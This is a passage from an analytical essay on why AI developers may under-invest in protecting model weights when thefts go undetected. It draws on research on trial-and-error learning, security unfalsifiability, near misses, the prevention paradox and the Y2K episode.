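A company can also learn from breaches at other companies. Gordon and colleagues extend the consultancy example to a company that joins an information-sharing group, whose members report their breaches to each other. From these reports, the company can predict its own savings with 85% accuracy. Joining raises the expected value of its best plan to $646,000, and it now hires the consultants immediately if it predicts high savings. Of that sum, $556,000 comes from these immediate hires and does not depend on what the company notices in its own first month. However, members can report only the breaches they know about, and if all of them miss most thefts, sharing their records will mostly spread false reassurance.

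### The hot stove effect

A company that waits and then reacts is learning by trial and error, which has a bias of its own. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. People tend to repeat what worked and drop what turned out badly. They therefore discover when they have overrated an option, because they keep choosing it, but never find out when they have underrated one, because they stop choosing it.

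This can happen even when people do not avoid an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2020) considers an option with an average payoff of zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. As new results come in, a first average of +1 will shrink to about 1/6, but a first average of −1 will shrink only to −2/3. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, learners end up with an average estimate of −0.14, and 59% of them put the payoff below zero. They all calculate their averages correctly, but the estimates are biased because learners collect more data after good results than after bad ones.

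Denrell and March present the effect as a bias against risky and novel options, but trial and error can also favour a risky option such as weak security. Denrell (2007), in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking*, notes that earlier simulations by March produced risk-seeking as well as risk-averse behaviour. The direction of the bias depends on which option gives bad results first, and strict security has drawbacks from the first day.

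Suppose strict security costs a developer $10 million a year. Lax security costs $2 million a year plus a 10% yearly chance of a theft that costs $200 million, for an average of $22 million a year. The developer tries each for a year, then sticks with whichever has the lower average cost so far, counting only the thefts it knows about. Most likely it learns of no theft during the trial, so it compares $10 million with $2 million and drops strict security. It will return to strict security only if known thefts push the average cost of lax security above $10 million. A single theft can do this only if it is discovered within the first 24 years of lax security.

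| Yearly chance of theft | Detection probability *d* | Cheaper option in truth | Chance that the developer drops lax security within 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Strict | 92% |
| 10% | 0.1 | Strict | 21% |
| 1% | 1 | Lax | 21% |

If the developer detects every theft, it will probably end up with the right policy, though this may take many years and an expensive theft. If it detects one theft in ten, it will probably stay with lax security, which is the wrong policy. A developer that faces a 1% risk and detects every theft will discover thefts at the same rate as the one that detects one in ten, and will behave the same way, but lax security is the right policy for it. The 21% of such developers that discover a theft early will switch to strict security and stay there, because they no longer see how lax security would have turned out. This is the hot stove effect that Denrell and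 March describe, and here it leads to too much security.

A visible breach can therefore reverse the bias, at least while people remember it. Denrell and March find that less reliable recall makes learners more willing to return to risky options, so a developer with high staff turnover might return to lax security even after a serious theft.

Two errors can keep a developer's security lax. The developer may overestimate the burden of strict security because it gave up too early. For example, a rule that two people must approve every access to the weights might cause long delays at first and much shorter ones once staff get used to it, but a developer that abandons the rule after a month won't find this out. The hot stove effect explains this error. The developer may also underestimate the danger of lax security. The theory would normally predict that this second error gets corrected, because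 the developer keeps choosing lax security and seeing the results, but undetected theft prevents the correction. The two errors reinforce each other, but only the second depends on *d*.

Denrell also proves that the bias changes direction if people collect more data after bad results than after good ones. Security teams often work this way, since an alarm sets off an investigation and a quiet month does not. A team might check its defences twice, then make ten more checks if the first two look bad but only one more if they look good. On average, it would rate its defences 0.14 standard deviations too high, because it would correct most of its false alarms but few of its false reassurances. Perfect Bayesian reasoners would have no bias on average, but more than half of them would still finish with a better opinion of the defences than they started with. A team can avoid the problem by making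 the same number of checks whatever the first ones show.

### Why security measures accumulate

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that new evidence leads organisations to keep adding security measures. People can learn from a successful attack that a system is insecure, but they can never observe that it is secure, because a later attack might succeed.

To refute the claim that a secure password needs more than six characters, someone would have to find a secure six-character password, and no observation can establish that a password is secure. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim, because someone might guess the password in the sixteenth year. A single successful guess would, however, refute the claim that a certain kind of password is sufficient.

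Herley goes through several ways of getting around the problem and finds that none works:

- A team can define security as meeting a list of goals and then check whether the system meets them. If an attack succeeds anyway, the team learns that its goals were not enough. Nothing can teach it that one of the goals was unnecessary.
- A team can prove mathematically that a system is secure, but the proof will rest on assumptions about the attacker. If the team underestimates what attackers can do, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. If it overestimates them, nothing will.
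- A team can make the weaker claim that a measure improves security, and compare people who use it with people who do not. If the two groups fare equally well, supporters of the measure still have replies. It may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference unless the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare to show up in the data: if it hits one user in a million each year, the comparison would have to follow millions of users for several years.

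A claim that a measure improves security can be tested only if its supporters say in advance under what conditions the measure should make a visible difference. Herley found no such testable support for the usual password advice, such as making passwords long, changing them regularly and never writing them down.

If no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary, useless measures accumulate, because people add them in response to newly discovered or merely imagined attacks and never find evidence for removing them. This matters most for measures that make continuing demands, such as rules that take staff time to follow. There is also no objective way to say which measures matter most. When other researchers surveyed 231 security experts about advice for ordinary users, the experts differed greatly in what they considered important.

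The resulting list can be impossible to follow. Someone with 100 accounts and a different random password of moderate strength for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, including which password belongs to which account. This is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of π. According to Herley, most users stop paying attention.

Herley assumes throughout that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, but this doesn't hold for undetected theft. A developer that thinks its defences are sufficient will normally learn otherwise when a theft succeeds, but only if it discovers the theft. If *d* is low, claims that a measure is sufficient become almost as hard to refute as claims that it is necessary. Most additions to the list of measures then come from imagined attacks rather than actual thefts. RAND's 38 routes to the weights are largely imagined attacks, since nobody had a record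 of weight thefts to draw on.

Researchers can also look for counterexamples themselves. Marcel Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, recommends that they keep searching for ways to defeat a defence, repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and start again. For example, researchers had proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, keeps information confidential, but four years later the guarantee failed against Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in timing. Such searches can show that a defence is insufficient before a theft occurs, but not that it is unnecessary, so the asymmetry that worries Herley remains.

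### Long lists and small budgets

Herley describes recommended measures that only ever accumulate, but this does not necessarily leave developers with too much security. Herley accepts that adopting every measure of this kind is incompatible with a limited budget, so some developers have to leave some out. They cannot rank the measures from the evidence, so they choose on some other basis, perhaps by what is cheap or easy to show an auditor.

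Waste can even make a larger budget necessary. In the earlier spending example, each $10 million halved the risk of theft, and the right budget against a $1 billion loss was about $44 million. If half of all security spending goes on useless measures and nobody can tell which half, each halving of the risk costs $20 million. The right budget then rises to about $68 million, and the remaining risk is still twice as high as before. A developer that spent $50 million would be spending more than an efficient developer needs to, wasting half of it, and still protecting its weights too little. Reviewers could therefore judge its security excessive or inadequate, depending on whether they examined its list of measures or its remaining risk.

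The two views do conflict when the people who impose a measure do not bear the burden of it. Password rules take up the time of everyone who logs in, but that time does not appear in the security team's budget. An AI developer's security team might likewise be able to impose approval steps on researchers without burdening itself, while it has to ask the finance department for money to redesign a data centre. If so, the developer could have too few expensive defences and too many rules that slow down its researchers, and its spending alone would not reveal the excess of rules.

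Managers can also remove a measure for reasons unrelated to evidence. A research director can abolish an approval rule because it is a nuisance, even though no observation could prove it useless. Whether measures accumulate or disappear may therefore depend on who has the final say. In the consultancy example, Gordon and colleagues point out that the security chief wants to hire the consultants at once, being responsible for breaches, while the finance chief, who must approve the spending, prefers to wait. The mechanism Herley describes is likely to dominate where the security chief decides, and the hot stove effect is likely to dominate where the decision belongs to someone who has to pay for the measure or work under it.

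### Poor protection without hidden attacks

Companies may also protect themselves too little even when they see every attack. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated 50 ransomware gangs attacking 5,000 companies, with 200 insurers selling cover. They took the size of ransoms, the cost of recovery and the strength of typical defences from published data. In their model, a company that spends 1% of its resources on security, about the real average, has a 28% chance of stopping an attack.

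In each round, every company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever minimises its expected loss for that round. Each gang then picks 100 companies at random and attacks those it expects to profit from and can afford to attack. Stronger defences make an attack less likely to succeed and more expensive.

When companies were free to choose, most of them did nothing in most rounds. Average protection soon fell almost to zero, and in all 100 runs of the simulation the companies eventually lost everything. Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required each company to invest a minimum share of its resources in every round:

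| Required minimum | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The companies lose everything, mostly to ransoms and recovery costs |
| 1% | The companies still lose everything, but most of it goes on security |
| 2% | Attacks soon stop; the companies keep a sizeable part of their wealth and spend less on security than under the 1% rule |
| 3% to 5% | Attacks also stop, but the companies spend more than they need to |

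The 2% rule works because it raises protection before the gangs grow rich. Within about ten rounds, the average company can stop more than 70% of attacks, and the gangs cannot afford to keep trying. Under the 1% rule, average protection takes about 600 rounds to get that high, and by then the gangs have taken enough money from the weakest companies to attack the strong ones. A company that improves its own security therefore also protects the others by depriving the gangs of income, but it ignores this benefit when it decides how much to spend. Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that the companies' problem is poor coordination.

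Poor learning explains little of this low protection, because a ransomware victim always knows about the attack. The companies see what share of them paid a ransom in the previous round and estimate their risk from that. Low protection alone therefore does not show that hidden attacks have misled anyone. These companies are also not under-securing in the sense used here, because each chooses what is best for itself given a fairly good estimate of its risk. Competition between AI developers could also lead to low protection, for a different reason.

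Short-sighted planning may also explain part of the result. The companies look only one round ahead, although about a third of their security spending keeps some of its value afterwards. A company that planned further ahead would invest more even if it cared nothing for the others, and the simulation does not separate this effect from that of the lack of coordination.

The outcome also depends on the assumption of a closed economy, in which companies gain no new wealth. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let the companies' wealth grow by 1% or more per round, that wealth kept growing even though average protection fell to zero. They warn that the growth rate can dominate the results, and they do not present the simulation as a realistic forecast.

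The mechanism probably applies less to the theft of model weights by states. A ransomware gang needs income from weak victims before it can attack strong ones, but an intelligence service gets its budget from a government. If one AI developer improves its security, a state that wants model weights may turn to another developer, in which case the first developer's spending would make the others less safe.

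One advantage of a required minimum is that it can work even if thefts stay hidden. If the simulated companies noticed only a tenth of the attacks, they would underestimate the danger and voluntarily invest even less. The 2% rule would still work almost as well, because it applies whatever the companies believe and the gangs respond to companies' actual defences. But choosing the right minimum would be harder. The simulation shows that attacks stop at 2% and that 5% is wasteful, whereas a regulator that could not see most thefts would have trouble telling whether a minimum had stopped them.

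## Experiments on learning from losses that were avoided or not seen

Psychologists have studied how people respond to a run of good results by having them choose, often repeatedly, between a safe option and one that occasionally causes a large loss. In most of these experiments people see every loss that occurs, so the results concern rare losses rather than hidden ones. A few experiments hide some outcomes, and these most closely resemble undetected theft.

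### Choosing by trial and error

In 2003 Greg Barron and Ido Erev published an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between two buttons on a screen. One button always paid $3. The other paid $4 with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise nothing, which is slightly better on average. The participants did not know this at the start, but they saw the result of each choice. Overall, 63% chose the risky button. Only 20% had chosen the risky option in 1979, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the same two options in words.

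Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) point out in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that the two experiments differed in more than one way. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects read the odds and chose once, while Barron and Erev's had to discover the odds and chose many times. To separate the effects of these differences, Hertwig and colleagues had 100 students in Haifa make each choice only once. Half read the odds, and the other half could press each button as often as they liked, without winning or losing anything, before choosing one for a real payoff.

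| Better option on average | Alternative | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Sure win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Sure win of 3 | 48% | 20% |
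| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In every row, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the students who had read about it. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in five of the six problems. Giving the rare outcome less weight sometimes led the samplers to the better option and sometimes to the worse one.

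The choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 most resembles a security budget, because people can accept a small, certain loss to avoid a small chance of a much larger one. Most people who read the odds took the sure loss, while most who sampled outcomes took the gamble. But a point was worth two cents, so the larger loss was only 64 cents. A company that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars has much more reason to work out the odds before it decides.

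### Why rare losses get too little weight

The students typically pressed the two buttons only about 15 times in total, and a rare outcome often does not appear in so few tries. For example, 18 of the 25 students who sampled the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 never saw a win.

Small samples lead more people to underestimate the chance of a rare event than to overestimate it. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of some event. About 285 will see the event exactly twice, as the odds imply, while 323 will see it more often and 392 will see it once or never. The average across all 1,000 people is still correct. In the experiment, 78% of samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

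The students also gave more weight to the results they saw last. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare loss is unlikely to be among the most recent results, so even someone who has seen it may give it too little weight.

Psychologists disagree about how much of this is bias and how much is sampling error. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) report Fox and Hadar's argument that people simply see too few rare events in small samples, but reply that sampling error is not the whole explanation. The original data give Fox and Hadar some support. In the problem with the sure loss of 3, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the 13 others did. The other seven (54%) accepted the sure loss,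 close to the 64% among students who had read the odds. With only 13 people, though, this comparison is weak evidence.

If small samples are the main problem, people should choose better as their records grow longer, but this depends on their seeing the losses. If a button has a 10% chance of loss per press, the chance of seeing no losses in seven presses is 48% when every loss is visible and 84% when three quarters are hidden.

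Seeing no losses was more misleading in the experiment than it would be for an AI developer. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* points out that the two groups differed in what they knew as well as in how they learned it. A student who never drew the loss of 32 had no way of knowing that it existed, whereas a developer knows that someone could steal its weights and is unsure only how likely this is.

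### Paying for security updates

Experiments with an explicit protective measure avoid part of this problem. In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues, 2020), people operated a simulated computer system for 20 periods of ten trials each. They lost 100 points if a security failure occurred, but could give up 10 points for an update that removed the risk. The best strategy was to update at the first opportunity.

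People updated less if they gained experience with the system before choosing, and also if the price varied and an update was sometimes free. Free updates made them slower to learn the best strategy, and many people behaved as if they meant to update when the price fell but then forgot. *Update now or later?* describes a similar experiment, in which people could pay a high price for an update immediately or risk an attack while waiting for a free one. Paying immediately was the best choice, but people learned from experience to delay.

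People in these experiments lost points when a failure occurred, so they could notice it. They still learned the wrong lesson, which suggests that rare losses can lead to weak security even when the detection probability, *d*, is 1. Low detection would probably make the error worse, but companies that protect themselves too little may be doing so simply because losses are rare.

Aharonov-Majar and colleagues recommend asking users to choose a default policy before they gain experience. Similarly, a developer could set its rules for access to a new model's weights before the model exists, when nobody can yet point to months without trouble. The rules might still weaken later, since experience can override what people have read. In the same experiments, people who learned that automatic updates existed made fewer manual ones, but this difference disappeared once they had used the system.

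### Near misses

A near miss gives people more to learn from than an uneventful year, but it does not always make them more cautious. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but clearly differently after a failure. They judged the manager by the outcome, although only chance separated the near miss from the failure.

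Dillon and Tinsley then gave some people information about a near miss and asked them to make a risky decision themselves. These people chose the riskier option more often than people without that information. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of risk comes from associations, while the estimate comes from following rules. If this is right, asking executives to estimate the chance of theft could miss the effect, because an executive could give the same figure as last year and still approve a smaller security budget.

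The effect also appears with natural hazards. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes research in which people who had experienced a near miss perceived less risk, even when they had information that the risk was high.

Near misses can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

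Many near misses can be interpreted in two ways. A security team that finds weights exposed but not downloaded could report that its checks worked or that anyone could have taken the weights. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". She argues that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act, and that the account given with those facts can change how people respond.

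Such effects may be weaker in real emergencies. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that approached South Carolina in 1996. Some residents evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found that this unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. But residents facing a hurricane have forecasts and official warnings to go by, and a developer has nothing comparable for theft.

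One pair of security experiments suggests the opposite. In *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (2013), Rosoff, Cui and John varied whether people had a near miss in mind and whether the options appeared as gains or losses. A near miss made people significantly more likely to choose the safer response when the options appeared as gains. People may have taken the near miss as a warning that they had almost lost something, which would fit the findings of Tinsley and colleagues.

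In their second experiment, Rosoff, Cui and John presented every option as a loss and had people recall one of three experiences. People who recalled an attack that had destroyed or exposed data chose safe responses most often, followed by those who recalled a near miss and then those who recalled a false alarm. The experiment did not include people with no such experience, so it cannot show whether a near miss made people more or less careful than they would otherwise have been.

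An undetected theft usually leaves the victim with none of these experiences, but it could sometimes resemble a false alarm. A monitoring system might flag unusual traffic while a thief copies the weights, and investigators might close the case after finding no proof of theft. The developer would then remember a real theft as a false alarm, the experience that led to the fewest safe choices.

These experiments also concern people deciding alone. At an AI developer, several people usually help set the security budget, and some may have found a near miss alarming while others found it reassuring. Dillon says that researchers still need to learn which view would prevail in a group.

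### Security professionals in a simulation game

*Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) tested whether professionals handle rare attacks better than students do. It compared 38 people attending a security conference, who had an average of 15 years' experience in computing and security, with 29 master's students who had none.

Each player ran a company for five simulated years and tried to earn as much profit as possible. Once a year, the player decided how much of the computing budget to spend on preventing attacks, detecting them and recovering from them, with up to 5% for each. Money spent on security was not available for making profits, and defences took time to build. Every run had five attacks, whose timing and severity were the same for all runs in the first level and random in the second.

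The players had ten minutes for each level and could restart as often as they liked. Together they completed 1,479 runs. Jalali compared each player's best profit and found no significant difference between professionals and students at either level. He concludes that both groups made similar errors in dealing with uncertain attacks.

The comparison slightly favours the students because they completed a median of 12 runs per level, against about 9 for the professionals, and a player with more attempts has more chances to get a high score. The same problem affects Jalali's finding that professionals learned from repeated play. Professionals who completed more runs achieved higher best scores, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.32 at the two levels, but this could happen without any learning. The students' correlations were slightly higher, at 0.39 and 0.34, although Jalali does not report them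 as significant.

When the attacks became random, the six professionals who had improved fastest against the fixed attacks fell by an average of 56% in the ranking of improvement, while the top six students fell by 22%. Some fall is likely by chance, since people at the top of a ranking have little room to rise. Jalali's explanation is that the professionals had fitted their strategies to one particular series of attacks. A developer that plans its defences around the thefts it knows about could make the same mistake.

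Jalali writes that a company that detects no attacks has little motivation to invest in security, but the game does not test this. In the game, attacks reduce the company's profits until it discovers them, by 10% if they affect one computer system in a hundred. Random changes in profits partly hide these losses, but the player can still see that something is wrong. A developer whose weights are stolen may see no such sign. The players also never went five years without an attack, so the game cannot show how a long quiet period would affect their spending.

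### Buying too much protection

In the largest of these experiments, 4,800 people in four countries chose protective measures and insurance against cyberattacks, and researchers then observed how safely they behaved online (Gómez, Branley-Bell and colleagues, 2025, *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour*). People often bought more security and more insurance than the economic optimum. Having insurance did not make them behave less safely afterwards. Their purchases were closer to the optimum when better protection lowered their insurance premium.

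This result is compatible with those on security updates if people's caution depends on how they learn about the danger. The people in this experiment bought protection before going online, so they had not yet been through a long period in which nothing happened. Similarly, people in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues were more willing to pay to avoid a rare loss when they had read about it than when they had sampled the outcomes. It may also matter that insurance is bought once and does not slow anyone down at work, whereas researchers at an AI developer have to put up with access controls every day.

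AI developers learn about theft from both description and experience. Their executives read reports and hear warnings from security specialists, which could lead them to buy too much protection. They also see each year pass without a detected theft. The experiments on security updates suggest that experience gradually outweighs description, so a developer would probably be most cautious just after an alarming report and relax as quiet years accumulate. But new reports keep arriving, and none of these experiments shows how often people need a reminder to remain cautious.

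### When people never see the outcome

Feedback is selective when people see some outcomes but not others. Sometimes what they see depends on what they decide. An employer learns how well the people it hires do their jobs, but not how the people it rejected would have done. The hot stove effect arises the same way. Feedback can also depend on the outcome itself. A developer may get a clear signal that a theft has happened, but never gets one that no theft has happened.

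Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that people who learned from selective and biased feedback made decisions as well as others did. They used their general knowledge of the task to fill in the outcomes they had not seen, rather than simply remembering those they had. This is the best experimental evidence against the idea that people automatically take "none detected" to mean "none happened".

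*What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three further experiments, which support the idea that people remember an unseen outcome as whatever they think was most likely. This works well when the most likely outcome is nearly always the true one, but less well for events that are fairly uncommon and very harmful, because the most likely outcome each time is that nothing happened.

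Suppose an executive correctly believes that the yearly probability of theft, *p*, is 0.30 and that *d* is 0.1. After a year without a detected theft, the probability that a theft happened anyway is

$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{none detected}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd} = \frac{0.27}{0.97} \approx 28\%$$

It is therefore more likely that no theft happened, and an executive who fills in the most likely outcome will remember a year without theft. After five such years, the executive will remember no thefts, but the expected number is about 1.4.

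The same habit can lead to exaggeration. A security chief who believes that *p* is 0.60 and *d* is 0.1 will put the probability of a theft in a quiet year at 57%. If the chief also fills in the most likely outcome for each year, the chief will count five quiet years as five years with a theft, although the expected number on the same assumptions is about 2.9. The executive and the security chief could therefore disagree more after the same five years than they did before, each convinced that experience had proved them right. This calculation extends the finding well beyond the simple decision tasks that researchers studied, but it shows how people could fill in each missing outcome sensibly and still misjudge the total.

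Showing people more outcomes does not always improve their decisions. Haffke and Hübner (2015), in *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles*, had people choose repeatedly between two lotteries. Without feedback, most people chose the lottery with the higher chance of winning and largely ignored how much they could win. Seeing the result of each choice did not change this. They began to consider both the chances and the amounts only when the experimenters told them whether each choice had been the best one. Someone who looks only at the chance of a good result will tend to prefer lax security, because it turns out well in most years, and might still prefer it if every theft were discovered.

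Telling people about losses they avoided can also have little effect. *The Role of Informative and Ambiguous Feedback in Avoidance Behavior* describes a task in which people could either try to categorise an item, and risk a penalty, or skip it. Some people who skipped an item learned what reward or penalty they had missed, while others received only a neutral acknowledgement. The two groups did not differ significantly in how rewarding they found skipping. They may already have understood what they were avoiding, or they may have paid little attention to the extra information. A security team that reports every attack it stops could likewise have little effect on executives, especially if they already assume that the defences work.

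## Studies of how successful prevention is judged and rewarded

Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox in 1981: a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. If a million people ate slightly less salt, and this lowered each person's ten-year risk of dying of heart disease from 10 to 8 in 10,000, the change would save 200 lives, but 4,999 of every 5,000 people would gain nothing from it. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* recounts Rose's conclusion that such measures can feel unrewarding, so public support for them may be weak. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* uses the phrase for the related fact that moderate drinkers account for more alcohol-related disease than heavy drinkers because there are so many more of them.

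The salt example does not depend on anyone misjudging anything. The phrase took on another meaning during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people applied it to doubts about restrictions. If restrictions slow the virus and the predicted deaths do not occur, some people conclude that the danger was never serious and that the restrictions were a waste.

Both versions could weaken security at an AI developer. Rose's paradox applies to researchers. A rule that two people must approve every access to the weights slows down all of them, though hardly any would steal anything, so a researcher can resent the rule even while believing that it works. The newer version applies to executives who see no thefts and decide that the rule was unnecessary. Proof that the rule had stopped a thief would probably persuade the executives, but it wouldn't reduce the delays for researchers.

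### Whether voters reward preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether American voters reward government spending before a disaster, on flood defences for example, or spending on compensation afterwards. They combined federal spending records, disaster damage and votes for nearly all US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and removed the effect of nationwide changes between elections, so neither a county's usual politics nor a president's national popularity should distort the result.

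If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Spending on disaster preparedness saved much more than it cost. A 1% increase over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar, in one cycle. After allowing for interest and the wear on things like levees, Healy and Malhotra put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar. The 0.105% estimate has a standard error of 0.042, which gives a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 for the total. These are average returns, and the next project might do less good than those the government had already chosen. From 1985 to 2004 the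 federal government nevertheless spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

This result seems to reflect the prevention paradox, but voters may simply like receiving money. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, won no votes, although people could presumably see it. Almost all preparedness spending was also collective, so the study cannot show whether voters failed to reward it because its benefits were invisible or because it did not pay them directly. Larger preparedness projects, which should be easier to notice, did not win more votes either.

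Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that voters are indifferent to prevention. In two large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and favoured candidates who pursued it. Ballot measures to fund or require disaster prevention also passed as often as others. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may want to reward prevention but seldom hear about it, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news.

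The two studies are compatible, because a survey question about a candidate's record on prevention gives respondents information that real voters lack. If this explanation is right, an AI developer's board could value security and still fail to reward a security chief whose successes it never sees, and asking board members how much they care about security would not reveal the problem.

Publicity might help governments get credit for prevention. In the late 1990s the US government gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for a highly visible preparedness programme called Project Impact. The change in the Democratic vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9% higher in participating counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake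 near Seattle. The programme reportedly helped to limit the earthquake's damage.

### The year 2000 problem

For decades programmers had stored years as two digits to save space, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. Nobody knew how many systems would fail, or how badly. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that the US government and American businesses spent about $100 billion on the problem, usually called Y2K. Estimates of worldwide spending ran as high as $500 billion.

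Hundreds of problems then came to light, but none caused serious disruption. The Senate committee lists delayed Medicare payments, credit card companies that billed customers twice and a spy satellite that worked less well than usual. The committee judged that the spending had been necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin disagrees in *The Y2K scare* (2005), arguing that most of the money was wasted and that organisations should have fixed only their most critical systems in advance and the rest when they failed. Böhme and Moore found the same strategy of waiting and reacting sensible for companies unsure which attacks to expect.

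The new year would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or had never been needed, so the quiet did not show which was true. Comparing organisations that prepared well with those that did little is more informative.

Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Many small businesses and schools elsewhere did nothing. Quiggin reports that Italy and these organisations had few problems, if any. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with World Bank funding, calculated spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center defended the spending but acknowledged that late starters had not yet done noticeably worse than early starters.

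A survey of Cambridge University's systems before the deadline, reported in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), supports the same conclusion. The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators and housed students. Some systems needed repair or replacement, but Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously affected the university even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. He had taken the risk seriously at first, and in 1996 he bought a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well, partly because of Y2K.

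Defenders of the spending have three main replies to this comparison:

- Latecomers benefited from the work of others. In 1996 repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but the Cooperation Center reports that automated tools later cut this to a few cents. Suppliers also sent out corrections. At Cambridge these covered all the major equipment that Y2K affected, including scanners, so customers who did little themselves still had some protection.
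- Many failures went unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents although reliable news services had described many. However, a date error that a company quietly corrects has usually done little harm, so Quiggin counts such cases as successes for fixing on failure.
- Tests had found real faults. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recounts how the carmaker Chrysler set a factory's clocks to 31 December 1999 and found that the security system would let nobody in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date faults in about three of them. Kraft considered all its controllers critical, so even three mattered, but this is far from a general collapse.

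Both men had reputations at stake. Thomas had led Y2K consulting for Deloitte, and Quiggin had publicly predicted in 1999 that little would happen.

On balance, the comparison supports Quiggin's view of ordinary systems. The laggards' good results are hard to explain if most repairs elsewhere were essential. The low cost of late repairs is also an argument for having waited, at least for organisations that did not need to find the faults first. The comparison is much weaker evidence about power grids and banks, because even countries that did little gave priority to critical systems. Quiggin also accepted that systems that had to run continuously deserved better protection.

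Whether people should have known this at the time is a separate question. In July 1998 Anderson still put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at about 5%. The estimated share of embedded chips that would fail was 2–3% in early 1999 and fell to 0.001% only after tests late that year. Quiggin thinks the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur that year, which implied that about twice as many would occur in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system, his best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was zero.

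That estimate was less certain than it sounds. If failures occur independently and average three a year, there is still a 5% chance of a year with none. On Gartner's proportions, an average of three in 1999 would mean five or six in 2000. Repairs already made presumably also helped keep the 1999 count at zero.

The same kind of comparison could be badly misleading for stolen weights, because a theft can go undiscovered. Serious Y2K failures were hard to miss because they disrupted somebody's work. Suppose that ten strict developers each face a 5% yearly chance of theft and discover half of all thefts, while ten lax developers each face a 30% chance and discover one theft in twenty. Over five years, the strict group would suffer an average of 2.5 thefts and discover 1.25, while the lax group would suffer 15 and discover 0.75. Anyone who compared only the known thefts would conclude that strict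 security had been a waste.

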